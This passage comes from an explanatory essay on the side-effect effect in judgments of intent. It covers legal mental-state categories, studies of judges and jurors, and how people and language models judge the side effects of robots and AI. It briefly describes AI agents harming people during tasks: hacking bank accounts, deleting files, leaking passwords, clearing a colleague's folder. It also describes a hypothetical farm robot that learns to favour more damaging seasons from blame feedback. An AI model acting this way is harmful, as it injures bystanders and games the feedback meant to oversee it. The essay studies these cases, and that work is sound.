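|---|---|---|---|
| Kills his wife for her life insurance | Purpose | Intention | Intent: aim |
| Kills the pilots to destroy the crate | Knowledge | The jury may find intention | Intent: certain knowledge |
| Ignores the risk that a cleaner is in the hangar | Recklessness | No intention | Intent if he accepts the death, otherwise negligence |
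| Never thinks that anybody might be there | Negligence | No intention | Negligence |

Australia's federal criminal code, which Malle and Nelson quote, also counts a result as intended if the person is aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events.

Whether the chairman harmed the environment intentionally in the legal sense therefore depends on the jurisdiction. Under the Model Penal Code, he harmed it knowingly but not purposely, while a German court would classify his state of mind as a form of intent. Ordinary Germans also call the harm intentional, but not because they have learned the legal terms. The household survey used the adverb *absichtlich*, and German lawyers reserve the related noun *Absicht* for the narrowest category of intent, in which the person aims at the result.

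### What French judges call intentional

If ordinary people use "intentionally" too broadly for some legal purposes, one remedy might be to let professionals decide. Kneer and Bourgeois-Gironde tested professional judges in France, where such judges decide nearly all criminal trials. They emailed the chairman experiment to about a hundred judges as an online questionnaire, and 36 completed it. Those 36 had nearly 17 years of experience on average, and none had heard of the Knobe effect.

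Each judge read both versions of the story in random order. Of the judges, 86% said the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, and 11% said he helped it intentionally. Because the sample was small, the share of similar French judges who would call the harm intentional could be from about 71% to 94%, but it is clearly a majority. Although the judges could see how similar the stories were, 78% answered the two questions differently, compared with only about a third of the people in Nichols and Ulatowski's study.

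Lawyers showed a weaker version of the same pattern. In a separate study of 59 French lawyers, Kneer and Bourgeois-Gironde found that 59% called a harmful side effect intentional and 21% called a helpful one intentional.

Kneer and Bourgeois-Gironde argue that the asymmetry can do damage in court even though nobody is prosecuted for a helpful side effect, because the problem lies in the harmful cases alone. If people call a harm intentional merely because the defendant foresaw it, they will treat him as if he had wanted it. He might then receive a punishment that the law reserves for people who acted on purpose.

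A minority of people use the narrow sense of "intentional." In Knobe's first experiment, 18% of those who read the harmful version did not call the harm intentional. If juries of twelve were drawn at random from such a population, about nine in ten would include at least one person who disagreed with the majority about a case like the chairman's. Those jurors might disagree about the verdict even if they agreed on all the facts.

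The experiment doesn't show that French judges make this mistake at work. They answered an everyday question about a story, with no charge or statute to apply. A judge might call the harm intentional in a questionnaire but use a stricter definition in court. Kneer and Bourgeois-Gironde suggest asking judges to answer as if they were in court, and asking them what they think "intentional" means. If the judges' own definition conflicted with their answers about the chairman, that would be good evidence of error.

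### Does a worse outcome seem more intentional?

Kneer and Bourgeois-Gironde then asked whether judges respond to *how* bad a side effect is. This matters because a legal system can function with a rule that counts foreseen harm as intended, but it is much harder to defend one that counts the same state of mind as more intentional when the damage is greater. For example, if someone knocks over a vase, its price shouldn't determine whether they did it intentionally.

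They gave another 32 French judges a story about the mayor of a small beach town. An adviser tells him that a new road will make traffic more efficient but harm the environment, and the mayor says he doesn't care at all about the environment. In the mild version, the building work temporarily disturbs nearby animals. In the severe version, the animals die and things do not return to normal.

The judges rated their agreement that the mayor intentionally harmed the environment on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 3.33 for the mild version and 5.18 for the severe one. The true difference is probably between about 0.6 and 3.1 points, so the study is good evidence that a difference exists but doesn't show precisely how large it is. Blame rose by a similar amount, from 3.53 to 5.59, which would fit the theory that a desire to blame distorts judgments of intention. Kneer and Bourgeois-Gironde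 called this the severity effect and suggested that the side-effect effect might be one instance of it.

Prochownik, Krebs and colleagues (2020), in *Not as Bad as Painted?*, noticed a problem with the mild version. Animals that put up with some noise and then go back to normal may not have been harmed. A judge who thinks so will disagree that the mayor "intentionally harmed the environment", whatever she thinks about his intentions. The experiment would then compare harm with no harm, as the original chairman experiment did, instead of comparing degrees of harm.

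Researchers translated the story into German and gave it to 80 law students and 80 people without legal training. Participants who disagreed that the mayor had intentionally harmed the environment then had to say whether they disagreed because he had not done it intentionally or because the environment had not been harmed.

The law students' average rating was 4.20 for the mild version and 4.95 for the severe one. This difference was significant on a one-tailed test, which looks for a difference in only one direction (p = 0.039), but not on the usual two-tailed test (p = 0.078). Five of the 41 students who read the mild version had disagreed because they saw no harm. Excluding them raised the average for that version to 4.50, and the difference was then not significant on either test.

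This supports Prochownik and colleagues less than it may seem to. Removing people who gave low ratings from one group was bound to narrow the gap. After the exclusions, the true difference could still be anywhere from about −0.4 to 1.3 points, so a moderate severity effect among law students remains possible. People without legal training showed a larger gap (4.48 versus 6.00). Only one of them had said there was no harm, and the effect remained without that person.

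A second experiment used four new stories in which even the milder outcome was plainly harmful. In one, a chief physician tests a new medication, and the patients lose either 10% of their hearing or all of it. Neither the 194 law students nor the 200 other participants gave significantly higher ratings of intentionality when the outcome was worse.

The difference in harm was small, however. The law students rated the harm at 5.4 out of 7 in the mild versions and 5.7 in the severe ones, and in one story they considered the supposedly milder outcome worse. Participants also had to imagine being a judge, unlike in the first experiment, which may have made them more careful. Prochownik and colleagues acknowledged that a stronger contrast might still produce a severity effect.

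A later handbook chapter, *How Much Harm Does It Take?* (2025), reports a study that used a larger difference in perceived harm and again found no severity effect in legal experts or laypeople. Oda's experiment with the lieutenant on Thompson Hill supports the same conclusion.

The side-effect effect among judges does not depend on the beach-town story, and these later studies do not undermine it. But there now seems to be little evidence that people call one clear harm more intentional than another because it is worse. The original result came from 32 judges and a story whose mild version some readers did not consider harmful. People's judgments of intent seem to depend strongly on whether there was any harm, and much less, if at all, on how severe it was.

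### How well people sort the four states

The Model Penal Code avoids the word "intentionally", but the terms it uses instead are useful only if jurors can apply them. Shen and colleagues wrote 30 short plots about a man called John, including one in which he drops wooden planks on a bike trail and two cyclists crash. Each plot had five versions with the same first and last sentences, and the middle sentence showed that John acted purposely, knowingly, recklessly, negligently or without fault. Nine professors of criminal law sorted the stories correctly 84% of the time.

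Shen and colleagues then asked 201 American adults to sort the stories, with the legal definitions in front of them. Guessing would have been right about 20% of the time.

| John's state of mind | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Purpose | 78% |
| Knowledge | 50% |
| Recklessness | 40% |
| Negligence | 48% |
| No fault | 88% |

People were good at recognising purpose and innocence but much worse at recognising the mental states in between. The stories also made the task easier than a trial would, because they stated what John was thinking. Jurors have to infer that from a defendant's actions, while two lawyers offer competing accounts.

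In other experiments, people rated how much punishment John deserved. They punished purpose most, and knowledge and recklessness about equally. The punishments for knowledge and recklessness differed significantly in only six of the 30 plots, and in one of those six, people punished recklessness more. Reading the legal definitions made little difference.

Either people can't tell knowledge from recklessness, or they can but don't think the difference matters. In *The Language of Mens Rea*, Ginther, Shen and colleagues (2014) tried to find out which by simplifying the definitions. They suspected that the phrase "consciously disregards" had misled people, because someone who knows that harm will follow also consciously disregards it. With the simpler definitions, correct answers for recklessness rose from 40% to 47%.

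Changing the stories helped more. In some of the original stories, a reckless John realised that harm was "very likely", which is close to knowing that it will happen. In a set of nine plots, only 42% of people recognised recklessness from that phrase and the statement that he decided to act anyway. When the phrase was changed to "realizes there is some risk", 70% did. In the best version of the experiment overall, people identified recklessness correctly 59% of the time.

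Even then, they did not punish knowledge more than recklessness. Ginther and colleagues conclude that most people see little moral difference between the two when both lead to harm. All the stories gave John a poor reason for acting, so the result may not apply to someone who takes a risk for a good reason. For homicide, though, the legal difference is enormous. Ginther and colleagues report that in Colorado, a knowing killing could mean up to 48 years of mandatory imprisonment, while a reckless one might lead only to probation.

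These experiments also suggest that people don't treat a foreseen harm just like an intended one. With the simplified definitions, the average punishment was 5.7 out of 9 for purpose, 4.9 for knowledge and 4.8 for recklessness. People who use "intentionally" for both kinds of harm may therefore still distinguish between them when asked a question that allows it. For example, they may say that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally but think he deserves less punishment than someone who set out to harm it.

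Some people say a person acted intentionally even when he did not know that harm would result. Ginther and colleagues describe a 2012 study by Pam Mueller, Lawrence Solan and John Darley about a workman who is electrocuted during an emergency repair. The study varied how likely his employer thought this was. In the reckless version, 35% of participants said the employer acted intentionally even when he put the risk at only 3%. English law would not treat this as intention, and German law might not either, since an employer who sees a 3% risk may well trust that nothing will happen.

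### "Knowingly" next to "recklessly"

When Guglielmo and Malle offered people several words for what the chairman did, most chose "knowingly" over "intentionally". In five studies in 2017, Mott and Solomon asked whether the use of "knowingly" depends just as much on the alternatives offered. Their participants, people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, imagined that they were jurors.

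The main story came from a real case in Massachusetts. Joseph steals a car, and the police chase him along a highway at about ninety miles an hour. He crosses to the wrong side of the road, hits an oncoming car and kills its driver, Chris. Joseph admits that he caused the death. The jurors have to decide whether he did so knowingly, which would make him guilty of second-degree murder.

When people were asked only whether Joseph caused the death knowingly, 58% said yes. When people were also asked whether he caused it recklessly, only 34% said he caused it knowingly. They could say yes to both questions, and most of those who said "knowingly" also said "recklessly". If six jurors voted independently at these rates, all six would say "knowingly" in about one jury in 25 without the second question, but in fewer than one in 500 with it.

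The pragmatic account of the chairman's case could also explain this. On that account, people want to express that Joseph is to blame, and once they can call him reckless, they no longer need to say he acted knowingly. Mott and Solomon tested this explanation by having the judge define recklessness and explain that Joseph would not be guilty of murder if he was merely reckless, without giving jurors the option to call him reckless. The share who said "knowingly" still fell, from 57% to 44%.

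In a follow-up, Mott and Solomon repeated this design and also asked how much blame Joseph deserved. People blamed him almost equally whether or not the instructions mentioned recklessness, with averages of 6.6 and 6.5 out of 7. Mentioning recklessness therefore seems to have changed what they meant by "knowingly" rather than what they thought of Joseph. Without that contrast, "knowingly" may mean little more than "not unknowingly", and Joseph knew that he was driving dangerously. When "recklessly" is also mentioned, "knowingly" suggests that he knew somebody would die.

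In another of the studies, half the participants read legal definitions, which said that a person causes a result knowingly if he is aware that it is practically certain. The other half read no definitions. The definitions had no clear effect of their own, but people in both halves were less likely to say "knowingly" when they also had a question about recklessness.

The problem arises with "recklessly" as well as "knowingly". In a story about a fatal crash in an amateur car race, 66% of participants said the driver caused the death recklessly, compared with 48% when the instructions also explained negligence.

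These people all answered alone, and a real jury might notice the ambiguity while discussing the case. But if discussion doesn't remove the effect, two defendants who did the same thing could receive different verdicts because only one judge's instructions mentioned recklessness. Judges could reduce this risk by always explaining the next less culpable state of mind, even when the jury can't convict on it. Mott and Solomon think this would bring jurors closer to the meaning lawmakers intend, since lawmakers know the full list of mental states.

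### Should the law use the everyday concept?

Malle and Nelson propose a different remedy. If jurors have trouble with legal definitions, the law could use ordinary concepts where people already have them. A juror who has used the word "intention" all her life won't forget its ordinary meaning because a judge reads out a definition, and if the legal meaning is slightly different, the ordinary meaning will interfere with it. Juries will then reach inconsistent verdicts, and the public will think the courts unjust. Malle and Nelson don't object to technical concepts, but they think lawmakers should give them new names.

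They therefore object to calling a foreseen result "obliquely intended". They argue that a person who expects a result without wanting it believes it will happen but does not intend it. He may still deserve severe punishment, in their view, but the law should give another reason for it. They cite their finding that 16 of 20 groups of students who discussed a version of the *Hyam* case concluded that Mrs Hyam did not kill the girls intentionally. However, she said she never thought that anybody would die. Students who believed her would have concluded that she did not foresee the deaths, so the case is a poor test of what people think about oblique intention.

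The chairman experiment is a much better test, and most people who take it call the foreseen harm intentional. Malle and Nelson knew of this result in 2003 but treated it as a bias that arises because people who feel hostile to someone are quick to see intention in what he does. They proposed adopting the five-component concept that they think people share, and helping jurors judge intentionality separately from blame. But if most people sincerely apply "intentionally" to foreseen harm, as the evidence against the pragmatic account suggests, the five components may not describe the ordinary concept.

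The choice of word may matter more than Malle and Nelson's proposal allows. Knobe found in 2004 that people are much less willing to say that harming the environment was the chairman's intention than that he harmed it intentionally. A statute that required the harm to be the defendant's intention would therefore come fairly close to the legal idea of purpose. Oregon's criminal code, which Malle and Nelson quote, instead defines "intentionally" as acting with a conscious objective. That definition is narrower than the way people ordinarily use the word, and the studies of "knowingly" give little reason to expect that people will follow it.

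Kneer and Bourgeois-Gironde make a more basic objection. Criminal law treats the guilty mind and the guilty act as separate elements, and a court must establish both before it considers punishment. If jurors judge the defendant's state of mind by how bad the outcome was, they count the same harm twice. The law could also hardly adopt the jurors' standard, because it would have to define, for every offence, how much harm turns foresight into intention.

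This objection is strongest against the severity effect, which later studies have mostly failed to find. It is weaker against a simple rule that any harm a person knows he will cause counts as intended. German and Australian law already contain such a rule, which does not require anyone to measure the damage. Since criminal trials are almost always about harm, courts applying the rule would treat defendants with the same knowledge alike. Kneer and Bourgeois-Gironde accept that the law could accommodate the side-effect effect fairly easily.

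Surveys cannot settle whether the law should follow lay opinion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experimental Jurisprudence* (2025), few researchers in the field think it should generally do so. Some defend the idea for criminal law in particular, arguing that people are more likely to obey laws that match their sense of justice, or that a democracy's laws ought to reflect that sense. Others think that agreement with ordinary usage is at most one reason to adopt a legal definition, and that better reasons can outweigh it.

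Courts have good reason to keep purpose and knowledge apart, at least where an offence depends on the difference. The legislators in *Feeney* knew their law would hurt women's chances, but many policymakers know that a policy will leave some group worse off. If knowledge were enough, courts would have to treat all of them as people who set out to discriminate. Courts can keep the two states of mind separate and still consider the damage. After the jury has decided what Victor wanted and what he knew, a judge can still give him a longer sentence because two pilots died and not one.

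## When people judge the side effects of robots and AI systems

A juror has to work out what a defendant wanted and knew, but someone judging a robot or a chatbot may doubt that it wants or knows anything at all. Even so, people often describe machines in these terms. The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the term "intentional stance" for predicting what a system will do by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires. When a self-driving car starts to indicate, it is easier to say that it "wants" to change lanes than to describe its software.

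People are especially tempted to attribute beliefs and intentions to systems that produce language. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) explain in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* that machines could not sustain a varied conversation until recently, so we are used to taking fluent language as a sign of the speaker's beliefs and intentions. They warn that this impression can be strong even when there is little evidence that the system has them.

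People still don't treat an AI system quite like a person. *Neural Dynamics of AI-attributed Irony Reveal a Partial Intentional Stance* (2025) reports that when a remark made no literal sense in context, people were less likely to think it was deliberate if it came from an AI companion than if it came from a human. They were also more likely to think the AI had misunderstood the situation. If people make the same assumption about actions, they may see an AI system's harmful side effect as a malfunction rather than something it chose to accept.

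### A human, a humanoid and an android

*You Did That on Purpose!* (Kegel and Ghanem, 2024) tested whether the side-effect effect extends to robots by comparing judgments of a human, a humanoid robot and an android. A humanoid robot has a roughly human shape but is plainly a machine, while an android looks much more like a person. People showed the effect for the human and the android but not for the humanoid. Kegel and Ghanem suggest that the effect becomes more relevant as robots become more human-like.

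Finding the effect for one robot but not another does not by itself show that a robot's appearance matters. Suppose the gap between harm and help were 20 points for the android and 12 for the humanoid, each with a margin of error of 15 points. Only the android's gap would be clearly different from zero, but the true gaps could easily be equal. Researchers have to compare the two gaps with each other.

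Other evidence suggests that appearance does matter, but differs on which robots people judge like humans. *Guilty Artificial Minds* (Stuart and Kneer, 2021) describes an experiment in which Malle and his colleagues asked people about a runaway trolley. People blamed a humanoid robot about as much as a human, but more mechanical robots received more blame than a human did for failing to save the larger number of people. Kegel and Ghanem, by contrast, found the human pattern only for the android.

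Kegel and Ghanem also used a mediation analysis to look for the reason behind the android result. This method tests whether a third factor links the version people read to the answer they gave. If blame were the link, for example, people who read about harm would blame the agent more, and this extra blame would explain why they were more likely to call the effect intentional. None of the existing explanations that Kegel and Ghanem tested explained the gap in the android's case. People may judge something that looks like a person the way they usually judge people, without forming a clear view of its attitudes or values. Or the questions may have measured those views too roughly.

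Emotion may also contribute. *Neural dynamics of mental state attribution to social robot faces* reports that emotional information about a social robot can make it seem more intentional, both in people's ratings and in how their brains automatically process what they see. A story about harm is more upsetting than a story about help, so it might also make a robot seem more intentional, though the evidence that emotion causes the asymmetry for human agents is weak.

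### The robot in the potato field

Stuart and Kneer's own experiment was about blame and knowledge. They gave 513 Americans a story about Jarvis, who manages a farming company's potato fields and uses a new fertilizer to increase the yield. The fertilizer pollutes the groundwater. Depending on the version, Jarvis was an employee, a subcontracting company, or a robot with artificial intelligence that "can make its own decisions".

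The story also varied in whether Jarvis knew about the pollution and whether the season was dry or rainy. In the dry season, the pollution is severe and many people suffer serious health problems. In the rainy season, rain dilutes the fertilizer and nobody's health suffers. In all, there were twelve versions, each read by about 43 people.

People thought the action was about equally wrong whether Jarvis was an employee, a company or a robot. Knowledge had the largest effect, with people blaming Jarvis much more if Jarvis knew about the pollution. They blamed the company almost exactly as much as the employee, and the robot somewhat less in most versions. For all three agents, people on average denied that Jarvis *wanted* to pollute the groundwater, even when Jarvis knew it would happen.

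People usually blame a human more when things turn out badly. Surprisingly, they blamed the robot less when the pollution made people ill than when rain prevented the harm, which Stuart and Kneer call the inverse outcome effect. There is good evidence that the weather affected blame for the robot differently from blame for the other two agents, but weaker evidence that harm lowered blame for the robot. That difference was just statistically significant when the robot knew about the pollution (p = 0.047) and just short of significance when it did not (p = 0.078).

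A similar pattern appeared when readers rated Jarvis's knowledge that the groundwater would be polluted. When people fell ill, readers credited the robot with less knowledge than the employee, although they had read in both cases that Jarvis knew. When nobody fell ill, they credited both with about the same knowledge. However, the overall test found no significant difference between the three agents in how the weather affected knowledge ratings. The effect on knowledge is therefore much less certain than the effect on blame.

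Stuart and Kneer also tested whether people credit a robot with knowledge only as a figure of speech. On one screen, readers rated four statements: that Jarvis knew about the pollution, "knew" about it (in quotation marks), had information about it, and was aware of it. If people thought a robot doesn't really know things, they should have preferred the more cautious wordings for the robot, but they showed no such preference. However, they did not have to choose between the wordings, so a reader who thought the robot merely had information could still agree that it "knew" in a loose sense. A forced choice might have produced a different result, as it did when Guglielmo and Malle offered people several words for what the chairman did.

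### Looking for a human to blame

Stuart and Kneer's preferred explanation for the inverse outcome effect involves what philosophers call a responsibility gap. Suppose a robot makes its own decisions and poisons a village's water. Its owner, user and programmer may not have intended, foreseen or been able to prevent the harm, so it might be unfair to blame them. If it also makes no sense to blame the robot, nobody is responsible.

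Stuart and Kneer hypothesize that people resist this conclusion. On their account, when villagers fall ill, somebody ought to answer for it, so people play down the robot's knowledge and blame so they can keep looking for a responsible human. When the rain prevents the illness, there is no harm to answer for, and people can blame the robot freely.

In an earlier draft, Stuart and Kneer offered two other explanations. People may use blame to teach. When harm was narrowly avoided, they would correct the robot, but when harm occurred, they would turn to the human whose behaviour they most want to change. Or people may use blame to deter others, and switching off one robot does not deter other robots. All three explanations imply that people shift blame from the robot to a human. Stuart and Kneer did not ask readers whom else they blamed, so the experiment cannot show whether this happened.

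*Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* compared judgments of a robot pilot and a human pilot in the United States, Japan and Germany. People considered the action about equally wrong for both pilots, but they held the robot much less responsible. The difference in responsibility was largest in Germany, at 1.22 times the typical spread of answers, compared with 0.80 in Japan and 0.62 in the United States. The robot's average responsibility rating was still above the midpoint of the scale, so people did not dismiss the idea that a machine could be responsible. These results fit the idea that people reserve some responsibility for a human.

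The inverse outcome effect is compatible with Kegel and Ghanem's result for the android because the two experiments varied different things. Kegel and Ghanem compared a good side effect with a bad one and asked about intention. In the fertilizer story, the side effect is pollution in every version, and only luck determines how much damage it does. A person could say that a robot harmed people intentionally but did not help them intentionally, and still blame it less when the harm occurred than when luck prevented it. The draft of *Guilty Artificial Minds* lists a question about whether Jarvis polluted the groundwater intentionally, but its results section covers only wrongness, blame, knowledge and desire.

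Stuart and Kneer warn of a danger when AI systems are trained on people's comments, since some comments may express blame. Suppose a farm robot can choose when to spread fertilizer and is penalized when people blame it. If people give it 4 points of blame after a dry season and 5 after a rainy one (invented figures), the robot will learn to prefer dry seasons, when the fertilizer does the most damage. This could happen only if people gave feedback after seeing the outcome and the effect proved more reliable than in the original experiment.

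### Boards and companies

People often judge an AI product together with the company that makes it, so how they judge companies matters. In *The Group Knobe Effect*, Michael and Szigeti (2018) replaced the chairman with a board that says, "We don't care at all about harming the environment." Of the participants who read about harm, 97% said the board harmed the environment intentionally, while 21% of those who read about help said the board helped it intentionally.

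To test whether people use "the board" as shorthand for its members, Michael and Szigeti told another 102 people that every member had personally opposed the programme and tried to stop it, but that the interests of the company and its shareholders had prevailed. Now 76% said that the board harmed the environment intentionally, and 23% that it helped intentionally. In a later experiment, 411 people judged both the board and its three named members. The asymmetry for the board remained after Michael and Szigeti controlled for people's judgments of the members. They concluded that people attribute intentions to the group itself.

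However, people showed the asymmetry for the members too, even when the members had opposed the programme and the board's rules gave them no way to influence the decision. It is hard to see how anyone could intentionally cause a result they had tried to prevent, so people may have made their answers about the members fit their answers about the board.

The last experiment, with 206 readers, removed individual people from the story. A company called ACME Inc. starts a programme after "data suggested" that it would increase profits and, depending on the version, harm or help the environment. Of those who read about harm, 87% called it intentional, compared with 44% of those who read about help. The true gap is probably between about 32 and 55 percentage points.

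This gap is much smaller than the one for the first board, mainly because people rated help as more intentional. On a scale from 0 to 8, the average rating for help rose from 1.3 to 4.1, while the rating for harm fell only from 7.5 to 6.8. One likely reason is that nobody at ACME says "We don't care at all." Michael and Szigeti also left out this remark in two of the experiments with opposed board members, and the ratings for help were 3.8 and 4.4. They changed other details too, so the comparison is not conclusive, but it suggests that much of the usual reluctance to call help intentional comes from hearing the agent dismiss it. Like the ACME story, an AI system's records probably won't include a statement of indifference.

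### How the description changes who gets blamed

Dawtry and Callan (2023), in *Hazardous machinery*, found that people judge a machine differently when it is called a robot. Participants read about accidents such as one at a car factory, where a metal rod on the production line impales a worker's shoulder. In the car factory story, the accident involved either "an autonomous fabrication robot" or "a fabrication machine", with everything else the same. Across 24 such stories, people thought robots had more self-control and other mental abilities than machines, and blamed them more. The differences were reliable but small, about 0.3 points on a seven-point scale.

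People blamed the manager responsible for safety equally in both cases, so the extra blame for the robot did not reduce the blame for the human. Dawtry and Callan assumed that people blame robots because they credit them with agency, and did not test whether blaming robots leads people to credit them with agency. That possibility is worth testing because some psychologists think that wanting to blame the chairman changes how people see his mind. Dawtry and Callan's assumption has some support from a third study, in which people credited a military robot with more agency and blamed it more for a civilian's death when it was described as more sophisticated.

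Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, used stories closer to today's AI agents. In the basic version, a user tells an AI system to make money, and it does so by hacking into bank accounts. Other versions change who chooses the goal, who chooses the method, and who carries it out. British and American participants rated each party's blame from 0 to 100.

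| What happens | Blame for the AI | Blame for the human |
|---|---|---|
| The user tells the AI to make money by hacking banks, and it does | 47 | 87 |
| The user tells the AI to make money, and it chooses to hack banks | 74 | 50 |
| The AI decides by itself to seek money and to hack banks | 73 | 49 |
| The AI tells a human to make money by hacking banks, and the human does | 57 | 87 |
| The AI tells a human to make money, and the human chooses to hack banks | 26 | 94 |

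When the user asked only for money, people put most of the blame on whichever party chose to hack the banks. But a human who made this choice received 94 points of blame, compared with 74 for an AI. When one party ordered the hacking and the other carried it out, people blamed the human more in either role. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see an AI as less able to refuse an order.

People also judged the AI's foresight differently depending on who chose the method. They rated its ability to foresee the outcome at 52 points when the user ordered the hacking and 69 when the AI chose to hack the banks itself, though the hack was the same in both cases. In a later study that added the system's developer to the story, this difference was not significant.

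Adding a developer who had skipped security tests hardly changed people's ratings of the AI, but it lowered their ratings of the user who had only asked for money. This does not fit easily with the idea that people excuse a machine so they can blame a human, because here they blamed both.

Another version kept the events the same but described the system as two parts, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. People blamed the tool somewhat more than the model that directed it. Blame for the user fell from 50 to 28. People who read a technical description of an AI agent may therefore blame its user less than people who read about "the AI".

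The hacking in these stories is a means of getting money, not a side effect. Carro and Lagnado also included no version with a good outcome and did not ask participants whether anyone acted "intentionally". Their study shows how people divide blame between an AI system and the humans around it, but it does not test the side-effect effect.

### From readers to raters

AI agents have already caused harm that nobody asked for, so people now have to make these judgments about real systems. In these experiments, members of the public judged imaginary agents in stories of a few sentences, while a professional rater may have training, written guidelines and a full transcript of what the system did.

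Judging a transcript is a different task from judging the fertilizer story, which states that the robot knows about the pollution. When the coding assistant notes in its log that clearing a folder will stop a colleague's report, the rater has to decide whether that information affected what the assistant did next. The outcome could influence the rater's answer more if the log is ambiguous than if it is clear.

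It is unclear whether raters would treat the assistant more like the humanoid or the android. The assistant has no face or body, so Kegel and Ghanem's result for the humanoid might suggest that raters would not show the effect. But the imaginary AI in Carro and Lagnado's stories drew heavy blame without a human appearance, and an assistant that writes "I'll clear this folder" resembles a person in its language.

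Raters also judge many cases, whereas most of these readers judged only one. Practice might make raters less likely to call a harmful side effect intentional, as reading a series of mostly harmless stories seems to have done for Cushman and Mele's participants. But reading case after case of agents that deleted files and leaked passwords might have the opposite effect.

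## Language models that judge intention

Another language model may rate the coding assistant's log. A model can grade thousands of transcripts in the time a person needs for a few. According to *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026), model judges have become standard in alignment work and in preference learning, where developers use scores for a model's answers to train it further. If these judges show the side-effect effect, that could influence how developers describe and train other models.

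Early tests gave mixed results. *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model* (2023) reports hundreds of runs of the chairman story on OpenAI's GPT-3.5. The model assigned the chairman "a lot of blame" in every run of the harmful version and "a lot of praise" in 99.2% of runs of the helpful version, whereas people in Knobe's experiments rated the praise he deserved at an average of only 1.4 out of 6. Almeida, Nunes and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning*, repeated eight experiments on four models, including GPT-4. The models tended to exaggerate the effects seen in people, partly because their answers varied less than people's did.

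These were all finished chatbots, so the results can't show which part of their training was responsible. In *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli (2025) tried to find out by testing models at two stages of training.

### Before and after fine-tuning

In the first stage, pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word or part of a word in a large body of text. A pretrained model can continue a document but has had little training in following instructions. Developers then fine-tune it, usually on example requests with good replies (supervised fine-tuning) and often also on people's choices between alternative replies.

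Raimondi and colleagues tested pretrained and fine-tuned versions of Llama, Mistral and Gemma models. They used 80 short scenarios from Ngo and colleagues' brain-scanning study, half with a harmful side effect and half with a helpful one. In one, Bill releases a gadget to meet a deadline. He knows it will kill babies, and he doesn't care at all about its effect on them. The researchers then asked each model, "Did Bill intentionally cause the death of babies?" and requested a number from 0 (not intentional) to 10 (fully intentional).

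Models choose their words partly at random and can give different ratings when asked the same question, so the researchers ran every scenario 283 times on each version. They measured the side-effect effect as the mean rating for harmful side effects minus the mean rating for helpful ones. The score is 0 if the two means are equal, and 10 if every harmful side effect is rated 10 and every helpful one is rated 0.

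The table shows the results. The number after each name is the model's size in billions of parameters, the numerical settings that training adjusts.

| Model | Pretrained: harm | Pretrained: help | Pretrained: gap | Fine-tuned: harm | Fine-tuned: help | Fine-tuned: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 3.63 | 3.68 | −0.05 | 6.97 | 5.27 | 1.70 |
| Llama 8B | 5.59 | 5.35 | 0.24 | 8.15 | 6.55 | 1.60 |
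| Mistral 7B | 3.61 | 3.55 | 0.06 | 8.06 | 6.39 | 1.67 |
| Gemma 2B | 3.56 | 3.65 | −0.09 | 7.76 | 4.68 | 3.08 |
| Gemma 9B | 4.76 | 4.25 | 0.51 | 9.92 | 6.09 | 3.83 |
| Gemma 27B | 4.83 | 4.44 | 0.39 | 9.83 | 3.76 | 6.07 |

In the three models of the main study (Llama 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 9B), the gap ranged from 0.06 to 0.51 before fine-tuning and from 1.60 to 3.83 after. The gap was also much larger after fine-tuning in the other three models.

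Raimondi and colleagues compare the models with 22 people who rated 20 of the same scenarios in an earlier study. These people gave harm an average of 7.62 and help 4.47, a gap of 3.15. Only the two larger Gemma models had a bigger gap, although Raimondi and colleagues say that models often amplify human biases. The gaps in both Llama models and in Mistral were about half the human gap, which is itself a rough estimate because the sample was so small.

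Four of the fine-tuned models also rated help above the midpoint of 5, so they leaned towards calling both kinds of side effect intentional, but they rated harm higher. Gemma 27B came closest to the answers people usually give about the chairman. It firmly rated the harm as intentional and leaned towards rating the help as unintentional.

The gap grew with size in the Gemma family but not in the Llama models, so there is little basis for a general rule about larger models. The 283 runs show very precisely how each model responds to these 80 scenarios, but they don't help establish such a rule, because they are not independent judges and cannot show how the model would respond to other stories. It would be more useful to know how much the gap varied between scenarios.

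### Two ways to get a gap of zero

Raimondi and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning introduces the bias, and call the pretrained models unbiased. But a model could have a gap of zero either because its ratings depend on what Bill wanted and knew rather than on whether babies died or benefited, or because they hardly depend on the scenario at all.

The second possibility is serious for a pretrained model, because any number from 0 to 10 is a plausible continuation of a prompt for such a number, whatever happens in the story. Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023) had a related problem when testing pretrained models for other biases in *Instructed to Bias*. The models kept producing more questions instead of answers, so the researchers compared how likely each model was to produce each permitted answer.

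The spread of the ratings is a further hint that they may have been almost as haphazard as random numbers. If a model chose whole numbers from 0 to 10 at random, its average over 40 scenarios would vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.5. For the three pretrained models in the main study, the standard deviation was about 0.6. However, ratings that tended to rise and fall together within a run would also increase the spread.

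Language models process text through a stack of layers, each of which passes a set of numbers, called activations, to the next. Raimondi and colleagues also compared the activations at the end of the harmful prompts with those at the end of the helpful ones. The two sets differed very little in the pretrained models but clearly in the middle and later layers of the fine-tuned ones.

This comparison doesn't distinguish bias from understanding. A model that understands the story should have different activations when babies die than when they benefit, even if its rating of Bill's intention doesn't depend on that difference. The pretrained models showed no such difference, which is consistent with their not using the scenario to produce their ratings.

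Two more kinds of scenario would help to show whether fine-tuning creates the asymmetry: one in which Bill builds the gadget in order to kill babies, and one in which he does not know it is dangerous. A model that judges intention should rate the first near 10 and the second near 0. If the pretrained models did this and still rated harmful and helpful side effects equally, there would be a strong case that fine-tuning creates the asymmetry. If they rated all these scenarios similarly, fine-tuning may only have taught them to answer the question, and the asymmetry could come from human writing they had learned from in pretraining.

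The fine-tuned models need the same check, because models can miss small but important changes in wording. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) reports that people considered it much less moral to campaign for the release of rightfully convicted prisoners than for the release of wrongfully convicted ones. The models largely rated the two campaigns as equally moral.

### Replacing the activations of one layer

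Raimondi and colleagues then tried to remove the gap without retraining the models. Their method, layer patching, works as follows:

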